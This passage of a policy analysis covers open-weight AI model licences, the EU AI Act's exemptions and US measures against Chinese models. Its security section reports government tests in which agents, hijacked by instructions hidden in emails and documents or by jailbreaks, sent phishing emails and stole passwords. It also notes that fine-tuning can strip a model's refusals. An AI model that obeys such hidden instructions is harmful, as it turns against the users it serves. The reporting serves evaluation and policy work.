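Meta explains that the clause allows someone who lives in the EU but works directly for a company based elsewhere to use the models for that job, but not for personal projects. Two programmers in the same building in Lyon could therefore have different rights if one has an American employer and the other a French one. Meta had given its reason for excluding the EU in July 2024, when it said it would not offer an earlier multimodal model there because regulation was unpredictable.

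Tencent, another Chinese company, used territorial clauses before MiniMax did. It released several models, including Hunyuan 3D, under versions of its Hunyuan Community License Agreement. The December 2024 version, for the video model HunyuanVideo, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea without giving a reason.

### A hospital, a host and a hobbyist

The table shows what three hypothetical users may do without asking the developer: a public hospital in Lyon that wants to run a model internally on its own servers, a US hosting company with annual revenue of $50 million that wants to sell access to the model, and a hobbyist in Seoul who wants to experiment at home.

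| Licence | Hospital in Lyon | American host | Hobbyist in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed | Needs an agreement | Allowed |
| Muse Spark Open | Allowed | Needs an agreement | Allowed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Allowed | Needs a commercial licence | Allowed |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Unclear | Needs authorisation | Allowed for personal use |
| MiniMax H3 | Needs a special licence | Needs a special licence | Needs a special licence |
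| Llama 4 | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| HunyuanVideo | Not allowed | Allowed outside the excluded places | Not allowed |

The entries for Muse Spark Open follow Financial Express's account, which mentions no territorial clause.

It is unclear whether M2.7 is free for the hospital to use. Treating patients in a public hospital is not primarily commercial, but the licence's list of free uses for non-profits covers only research and education. The hospital should write to MiniMax before relying on the model.

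K3's exemption for internal use ends when outputs reach third parties. A letter to a patient drafted with K3 would probably fall outside the exemption, but the hospital could still send it because the hospital doesn't sell access to models. A private hospital group might have to display "Kimi K3" on its patient website if the service brought in more than $20 million a month.

### Whether the conditions hold

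Tse and colleagues found that licence conditions can get lost when people upload altered models. K3's licence requires anyone who passes on the files to include its text, and H3's requires them to give every recipient the agreement. Both depend on each person in the chain complying. If 80% of uploaders kept the terms in each round of copying, about half of the copies would still have them after three rounds (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

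Someone who downloads an altered K3 that an uploader has wrongly labelled "MIT" gains no extra rights, because the uploader had none to give. But a person who never saw Moonshot's terms has not accepted them as a contract, so Moonshot could probably object only if it has a copyright in the weights. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, and the question matters much more for K3 than for GLM-5.2.

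There is no well-known case of a developer suing over the licence of an open-weight model. The closest thing to enforcement seems to have happened through a business deal. According to a user in the M2.7 discussion, the coding company Cursor used Kimi K2.5 for its Composer model through the host Fireworks AI. Fireworks had an agreement with Moonshot, so Cursor had to follow Fireworks' terms. K3's exemption for certified hosts makes the same arrangement part of the licence.

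Hosting terms are probably the easiest conditions to enforce. A host advertises K3 by name on public marketplaces, and it has a registered address and money to lose. Its customers may also prefer a provider the developer approves of. The branding duty is harder to enforce because a company that breaks it hides the model's name, though people who know K3 well might recognise its answers. A territorial clause is almost unenforceable against a hobbyist in Seoul. It mainly restrains companies with lawyers, and refusing a licence to those companies also prevents the most useful work.

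### Protecting revenue and preventing harm

Nearly all the conditions described so far concern who may make money from a model. K3's licence lists no forbidden purposes and only requires users to obey applicable law. An extortion gang that runs K3 privately doesn't trigger the hosting or branding terms. Its crimes would breach the licence, but a possible claim from Moonshot adds very little deterrent for a gang already risking prison.

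Use restrictions at least address harm directly. M2.7's licence forbids five kinds of use, even for personal users: producing illegal content, supporting any military purpose, exploiting or harming minors, spreading falsehoods intended to cause harm, and promoting discrimination. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also lists prohibited uses. These lists don't deter determined people either, and a licence ban is unlikely to have stopped Vapor Panda's espionage. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military use, which Meta prohibited, on an early Llama model.

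Restrictions have more influence on people who work in public and want to stay within the rules. The maker of an uncensored version of another video model asked on H3's page whether they could do the same with H3 and offer the result on a website. The developer can refuse such a request. Unlike the MIT licence, a licence with use restrictions also gives the developer grounds to ask Hugging Face to remove a harmful altered version.

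H3's licence also contains terms that may be more useful because hosts can comply with them. According to Atlas Cloud, those who offer H3 to others must build and test safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report it, and suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. The weak point is MiniMax's willingness to check compliance, and automatic approval of applicants would not be an encouraging sign.

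The developers' technical safeguards are separate from their licences. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though it acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave its model extra safety training and found that the model met the company's internal risk thresholds. Refusals are more likely than licence terms to hinder a malicious user, at least in an unaltered copy of a model.

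Moonshot, Meta and Mistral could use their agreements with hosts to require customer checks and monitoring as well as payment. K3's public licence does not require customer checks or monitoring, and the terms of the private agreements are unknown. Such requirements would cover much of K3's use, since few people own the dozen data-centre chips it needs. They would cover less of Muse Spark Open's use, because Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes running that model on Apple desktop computers, without a host.

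## The European Union's AI Act and open models

The EU's AI Act spares developers of open-weight models part of its paperwork if the licence is free enough and the model is not among the most capable. GLM-5.2 may well qualify. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 almost certainly don't, because of their licence terms for hosts.

### Duties that remain and duties that fall away

The Act puts duties on the *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, published its interpretation of these rules on 18 July 2025 in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.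 The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces the rules, so developers have good reason to follow them. Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a model to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. A free and open-source licence removes some of these duties if the provider also publishes the weights, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use it.

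| Duty | Other licences | Free and open-source licence | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

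The Commission justifies the exemption partly by citing the benefits of open models for research and the European economy. It also argues that publishing the weights and instructions already provides much of the transparency that the documents are meant to provide. But the weights don't show what the developer trained on, or whether it respected authors who had opted out, so the two copyright duties remain.

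The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the model is on the EU market. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the duty by copying the texts in China. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, says in *Just in time* that the developer must publish the training summary on its website and on all of the model's public distribution channels. For GLM-5.2, that would include its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope.

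### Which licences qualify

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. It may require people to credit the developer, or to pass the model on under similar terms. The European Commission gives examples of terms that would disqualify it:

- limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbidding people to redistribute the model
- requiring an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
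- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Charging for the model in other ways disqualifies it too, for instance if academics use it for free and companies pay. Optional paid services are fine.

The MIT licence easily meets the exemption's licensing requirement. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.2 through its own service, but nobody has to buy this access to use the weights, so the sales should not disqualify the company from the exemption.

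Kimi K3's licence does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because it sets a $20 million revenue threshold for hosts. The exemption covers a whole release or none of it, so Moonshot loses it entirely, even though the condition is aimed at cloud companies. Muse Spark Open's threshold for hosts also disqualifies it.

GLM-5.3 is a slightly harder case, because Z.ai presents its condition for hosts with revenue above $10 billion as a security review. The Commission accepts safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users. Z.ai's condition probably doesn't qualify, because it depends on a host's revenue rather than on what its customers do with the model.

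MiniMax H3's licence also fails to qualify for the exemption, because it withholds rights from everyone in the EU. The Commission lets developers check users' identities for security, but not in a way that discriminates by country of origin. MiniMax might argue that it doesn't need the exemption because a model it keeps off the EU market is outside the Act, but that argument has problems, discussed below.

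Without the exemption, Moonshot has to write some documents and appoint a representative, which probably costs much less than it could earn from hosts. The exemption is therefore unlikely to persuade a developer with a valuable model to choose the MIT licence.

### Why the most capable models lose the exemption

A model with *systemic risk* gets no exemption, whatever its licence. The Act uses this term for models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could have serious, widespread effects in the EU. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

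The reasons for the exemption don't apply well to such models. Anyone can inspect published weights, but inspection doesn't show whether the developer checked what harm the model could do if misused. Publication also makes the danger harder to manage. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, compliance measures may be harder to put in place after an open release, so the Commission especially needs to hear about planned releases early. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

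The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply, acknowledges the same difficulty. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss are a good example of work that has to be done before release.

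The Act presumes that a model has high-impact abilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts nearly all the compute that improves the model, including fine-tuning. It also counts the compute used to generate private training data, even the samples the developer throws away. It leaves out evaluations and failed experiments. Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30%.

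A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category. This is particularly sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. GLM-5.3's cyber scores would be an obvious reason to consider designating it.

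GLM-5's main training run used about two thirds of the threshold amount of compute. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after that run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the developer releases the results under new names. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both descend from GLM-5's main run, their further training counts towards one total. Z.ai could therefore cross the threshold through a series of small updates.

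OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out three days after the duties began to apply. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier for GLM-5. That is well below the threshold, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence is open-source, so it probably qualifies for the exemption.

Distillation makes the threshold easier to avoid. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total. The small model can therefore gain some of the larger model's ability while staying below 10^25 floating-point operations.

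### A developer that excludes the EU

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The Commission considers that this sale places the model on the EU market, and it normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion covers products meant for sale there, the company is instead treated as the provider of the model as well as the product.

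A company in Singapore might build an advertising tool on MiniMax H3 and sell it in Germany. If MiniMax's exclusion counts, the company would have to document H3, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and have a representative in the EU. If H3 had systemic risk, the company would take on the safety duties too. But it didn't train H3 and can't know everything that went into it. The Commission reduces the duties of companies that modify a model, but not of companies in this position. The company would also be breaching H3's licence, so it would do better to choose another model.

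The exclusion in MiniMax's licence for the H3 weights may protect the company less than it hopes. Customers everywhere can use H3 through MiniMax's own service, and offering a model in the EU through an API counts as placing it on the market. If H3 is a general-purpose model by the Commission's test, MiniMax is probably its provider despite the exclusion.

Meta's exclusion for Llama 4 doesn't cover products that others build with the models. If an American company sells such a product in the EU, Meta probably remains the provider of the model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

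The guidelines discuss an exclusion only for models built into products. They are less clear about a model that people in Paris can download even though its licence forbids it. Uploading a model to a public site for download on the EU market counts as placing it on that market. MiniMax could argue that its licence shows it is not supplying H3 there, and the Commission could reply that nothing stops the download. A hobbyist who downloads H3 doesn't become its provider, because the Act covers supply in the course of a commercial activity.

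### Changing somebody else's model

A company that fine-tunes a model doesn't usually become its provider. The Commission thinks this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For GLM-5.2, the estimate for GLM-5's main training gives at least

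6.8 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 1.6 million chip-hours, or $4.7 million, at the chip speed and price assumed earlier. A hospital that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on its own medical notes would use far fewer chip-hours.

When nobody outside the developer can estimate the original compute, the modifier instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model. The lower threshold costs about $70,000 to reach on the same assumptions. If Z.ai had published too little for anyone to estimate GLM-5.2's training compute, and the model didn't have systemic risk, people who modified it could have taken on a provider's duties with about a seventieth of the compute otherwise needed.

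A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

The rule of thumb works well for sparing small companies, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous changes. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts to retrain their filtered models took about 34 chip-hours each. Removing a large model's refusals would take more than that, but far less than a third of the compute used to train it originally. Someone could therefore make a model much riskier and conclude from the compute alone that they have no obligations under the Act.

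The Commission calls the test "indicative", so it could rely on the change in systemic risk instead. Even then, a volunteer who uploads an altered model for no commercial purpose might be outside the Act altogether. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the test today and says it designed it mainly for the future.

### Enforcing the rules against developers abroad

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If a developer uploads a model to another company's site, the developer is the provider. Hosting GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face therefore leaves Z.ai with the provider's duties and doesn't make Hugging Face the provider.

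Making Z.ai comply could be difficult. Developers based outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact. The open-source exemption removes this duty, even though an open-weight developer can reach millions of European users without an office or customers in the EU.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider to the Commission's AI Office.

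These powers have an uneven effect on open-weight models. The AI Office could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help by downloading it, as CAISI did. But an order to withdraw the model would leave existing copies in use, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU. The Commission has more influence over a developer that also sells a hosted service to Europeans, because the developer could lose those sales.

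The AI Office also has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and can precede formal investigations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten firms had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a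 training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients of the questions included several Chinese companies, but doesn't name them. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover the training summary, so some of the questions probably concerned open-weight models.

The later steps that became public concerned closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and an open letter urging the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. None of these accounts mentions an order or a fine against the developer of an open-weight model.

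In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, the founder of a firm that represents foreign developers in the EU, describes some of what the AI Office now expects. Mätzler writes that supervision was very cooperative before August. By now, according to Mätzler, developers should have checked whether their models have systemic risk, prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to meet its requirements.

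### Mistral and Apertus

Mistral, which is based in Paris, signed the Code of Practice, but Meta had not done so by the end of July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signing doesn't change a developer's legal duties, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The Commission says that developers who don't sign may face more questions and more requests to evaluate their models. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type, but nothing on testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

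Mistral chooses its licences model by model. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 in 2023, and Large 3 under the same licence in December 2025. Hosts of Large 4 must obtain a commercial licence, which the Commission gives as an example of a term that disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption. The best-known European developer of open models therefore can't use the exemption for its largest one.

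Losing the exemption probably matters little to Mistral. As a French company it needs no representative, and large customers would want much of the documentation anyway. If Large 4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, it would not be exempt under any licence.

Apertus is much more fully open. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data. The team removed content from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it, both in older collections of web pages and in new ones.

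Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act applies to Apertus only if its makers place it on the EU market. They might argue that universities giving away a research model are not engaged in a commercial activity. They designed Apertus to comply with the Act regardless. Its licence qualifies for the exemption, which would spare them from appointing a representative, and the larger version appears to be below the threshold for systemic risk. Its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

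6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is close to the estimate for GLM-5's main training, although Apertus, unlike GLM-5.2, was never near the frontier. GLM-5.2 had further training and came out nine months later, when developers knew how to get more from the same compute. A fixed compute threshold can't distinguish between the two models, so the Commission will have to use its power to designate models below 10^25 if it wants to keep up with such improvements.

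Compliance with the copyright duties is also easier to check for Apertus. A publisher can reconstruct the training data and search for its own articles, whereas with Large 4 the publisher has to rely on Mistral's summary and on the Commission to verify that summary.

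## The United States: promoting its own open models, discouraging Chinese ones

The EU's AI Act applies equally to GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, wherever their developers are. The United States has no comparable federal law on open-weight models, and its policy depends heavily on a model's country of origin. The government encourages American companies to publish weights and tries to discourage American customers from using Chinese models. Discouraging use has been harder, because most of the government's powers apply to companies and shipments, and many people already have the files.

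### From monitoring to promotion

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, NTIA (2024), published a review ordered by President Biden of powerful open-weight models. NTIA considered whether to restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks while preparing to respond, or promote openness. It recommended monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified, but it did not rule out future restrictions.

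In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on closed models. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that companies needed a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, and that officials would normally refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule did not cover published weights, so a developer that needed a licence to send a model to one customer in India could have posted the same files publicly without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it never formally repealed it.

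Trump's own policy was more enthusiastic about open models. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. FedScoop (2025) quotes its call for "leading open models founded on American values", which the administration thought could become global standards in parts of business and research. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes the plan as a blueprint, so its effect depends on what federal agencies do with it. Under the plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it published its first results that September.

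NTIA had been concerned with what people might do with published weights, regardless of who published them. The Action Plan also put great emphasis on which country the weights came from.

### Which American developers publish weights

Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. Its warnings about GLM-5.3 suggest that it does so partly because a company that runs its own models can ban the hackers it detects. Closed models also protect its income.

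OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed and publish the weights of smaller ones, gpt-oss and Gemma. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said that powerful open models would give "swing states" an incentive to build on American technology rather than technology from authoritarian countries. It also mentioned governments that cannot let their data leave the country and so cannot use a service hosted abroad.

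The argument about swing states became stronger in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5. According to the National Law Review, President Macron of France warned at that month's G7 summit that an American power to switch off access would harm American AI companies as well as the economies relying on them. A foreign government that downloads an American open-weight model has much less to fear from such an order.

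Meta moved to closed models in April 2026 and returned to large open-weight releases in October with Muse Spark Open. Meta presents it as the most capable American open-weight model and compares it with leading Chinese models. But Anews reports that Meta had announced two closed "frontier" models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days earlier. Like OpenAI and Google, Meta now offers both open and closed models, but its open model is about seven times the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

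Several companies have made open weights a larger part of their business. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* lists Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam among American open-weight models, and the start-up Thinking Machines also publishes weights. Nvidia has an interest in open weights because people who run their own models need chips.

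Arcee, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, took a bigger financial risk, spending $20 million, nearly half of the money it had raised, on a 33-day training run for a model with 399 billion weights, according to VentureBeat. It released a reasoning version under Apache 2.0 in 2026. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, said that developers and companies need models they can "inspect, post-train, host, distill, and own". Arcee also hopes to attract American firms that are uneasy about depending on Chinese models. The model uses 13 billion weights per token, and Arcee assembled 20 trillion tokens to train it. The formula used for GLM-5 gives an estimate of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute for GLM-5's main training.

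It isn't always clear which models count as American. VentureBeat notes that Cursor and Nvidia have released variants of Chinese models, which carry an American company's name but retain most of the Chinese developer's training.

### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice known as distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

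NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes Kratsios, who wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. He objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale, but not to people openly distilling models to make smaller ones.

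Kratsios did not back this up with evidence that others could check, which was the main complaint of the researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Some evidence came from elsewhere. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then analysed many of the model's answers and found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of them. In February, Anthropic had also accused Moonshot of using fake accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

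The dates cast some doubt on the claim about Fable. Because of the June order, the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch, which is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. But Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training, which follows the main training run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the American broadcaster VOA that blocking distillation would affect Chinese developers soonest at this stage.

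The figures from February also point to post-training. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens each, the 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the text Z.ai used in GLM-5's main training. So little text would hardly affect a model's general knowledge, but good examples of solving hard problems could still improve its performance.

Moonshot denied the charge. It told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture and not from distillation, according to VOA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

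On 27 July Moonshot published the weights anyway, under a licence with conditions for large hosts. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that Moonshot did so because open weights lower barriers to access and give users more privacy and control over their data. The same day, China's commerce ministry said the threatened sanctions had no factual or legal basis and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

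American companies made further accusations in September. Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies can see their own logs, so their claims deserve some weight. But they compete with Moonshot, and evidence that people queried their models does not establish that the outputs were used to train K3.

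### What K3's weights can show

The Insider suggested that publishing the weights might clarify where K3 came from, and it does help with some questions. A hosted service can give a model hidden instructions about what to call itself, but anyone with the weights can run K3 without those instructions and measure how often it identifies itself as Claude. Researchers can also examine the architecture that Moonshot credits for the gains. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot published a 47-page technical report with the weights. But confirming that the architecture is better would not rule out distillation, because K3 could have benefited from both.

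K3's weights don't show which texts it was trained on. Many people post their conversations with Claude online, so K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from ordinary web pages. Conversely, a developer that distilled Claude could replace the name in the text before training on it. Greenblatt's analysis makes it likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's output, but not that Moonshot collected it deliberately or that it came from Fable.

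K3's pattern of strengths is no more conclusive. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker than American models at building exploits. Fable's safeguards block most requests for exploits, so a model trained on its answers could see many examples of programming but few of hacking. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had distilled nothing and had put little effort into training it to hack.

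Anthropic could run a better test using its own records. It could compare the probabilities K3 assigns to 10,000 answers that Fable gave to the suspected accounts and to 10,000 similar answers that Fable gave only inside the company. If Moonshot trained K3 on the first set, K3 would tend to assign a higher probability to the exact words of those answers. If neither set had appeared online, training on web pages could not explain a consistent difference. Because Moonshot published the weights, outsiders could check the result, but only if Anthropic shared the texts. A negative result would prove less, because Moonshot might have rewritten the answers or used each one too few times to leave a clear trace.

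Testing the weights could not show who opened the accounts or settle whether distillation is theft. American copyright requires a human author, so Anthropic would struggle to claim copyright in text that Fable wrote. Its clearest complaint would probably be that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service.

### Security and censorship

K3's safety for users depends little on whether Moonshot copied Fable. CAISI has tested several Chinese models for weaknesses that could harm their users, and the results vary considerably.

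In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some tests covered *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

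GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when CAISI tested it on four kinds of hijacking task, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation, but never succeeded. When it then had a program search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

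GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without a stated criminal purpose. An American company that uses GLM-5.2 to handle email should worry less about hijacking than the DeepSeek results suggest, but the lower hijacking risk does not protect people from attackers who run their own copies of the model.

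CAISI tested for censorship by measuring how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. The Israeli technology site iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that the pattern appeared in both English and Chinese.

For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and calculated the average share of the party's talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a censorship test.

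A company that uses a Kimi model to sort English-language complaints will probably never notice the censorship. It matters much more to a publisher or a school that asks about Chinese politics in Chinese. Running the model privately stops the developer from seeing the questions, but the bias remains because it is in the weights. Fine-tuning might reduce the bias if whoever does it knows what to look for.

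CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in what it finds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, which makes its criticism more credible. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4-Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

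### Which measures reach a downloaded copy

American officials have discussed many ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The table shows how each would affect a copy that an American company already has on its own machines.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Effect on an existing private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Z.ai listed since January 2025 | None |
| Treasury sanctions | Threatened in July 2026 | Unclear |
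| Procurement ban | Under discussion | Federal agencies would have to stop using it |
| Security warnings | Under discussion | None in law |
| Liability for hosts | Proposed but not adopted | None |
| Supply-chain rules | Drafted but not adopted | Could forbid its use |
| Public disclosure | Under discussion | The company would have to declare it |
| Congressional inquiries | Under way | The company may have to answer questions |
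| Overseas computing rule | In force since November 2026 | None |

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, summarises an Axios report on several of these ideas. It describes the Entity List as a way to block American access to a Chinese company's technology. That description is doubtful, because the list restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may download from it.

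Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to do business with Moonshot. Their effect would depend partly on the licence. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to offer K3, and sanctions could make that agreement illegal. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence needs no further dealings with Z.ai. It is less certain whether the company could keep using the files if the Treasury sanctioned Z.ai, because that would depend on the terms of the sanctions.

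The government can act quickly when it is the customer. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though a court blocked parts of the action a month later. The government does not always know which models it uses, however. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was helping people search proposed regulations with a model from Alibaba, a company the FBI had accused of copying Anthropic's technology.

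The supply-chain rules could have the widest reach. If the Commerce Department based them on its existing powers over foreign technology, which cover use as well as purchase, it could order private companies to stop running a model they had already downloaded. According to Axios, officials worried about the effect on innovation stopped an earlier draft, but several of them have since left. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House prefers bans on specific models to a general ban.

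A ban would also have to define what counts as K3, since altered copies can circulate under other names. A ban on only the files that Moonshot published would not cover those copies, but if it included every derivative, companies would need a way to trace which models theirs were derived from.

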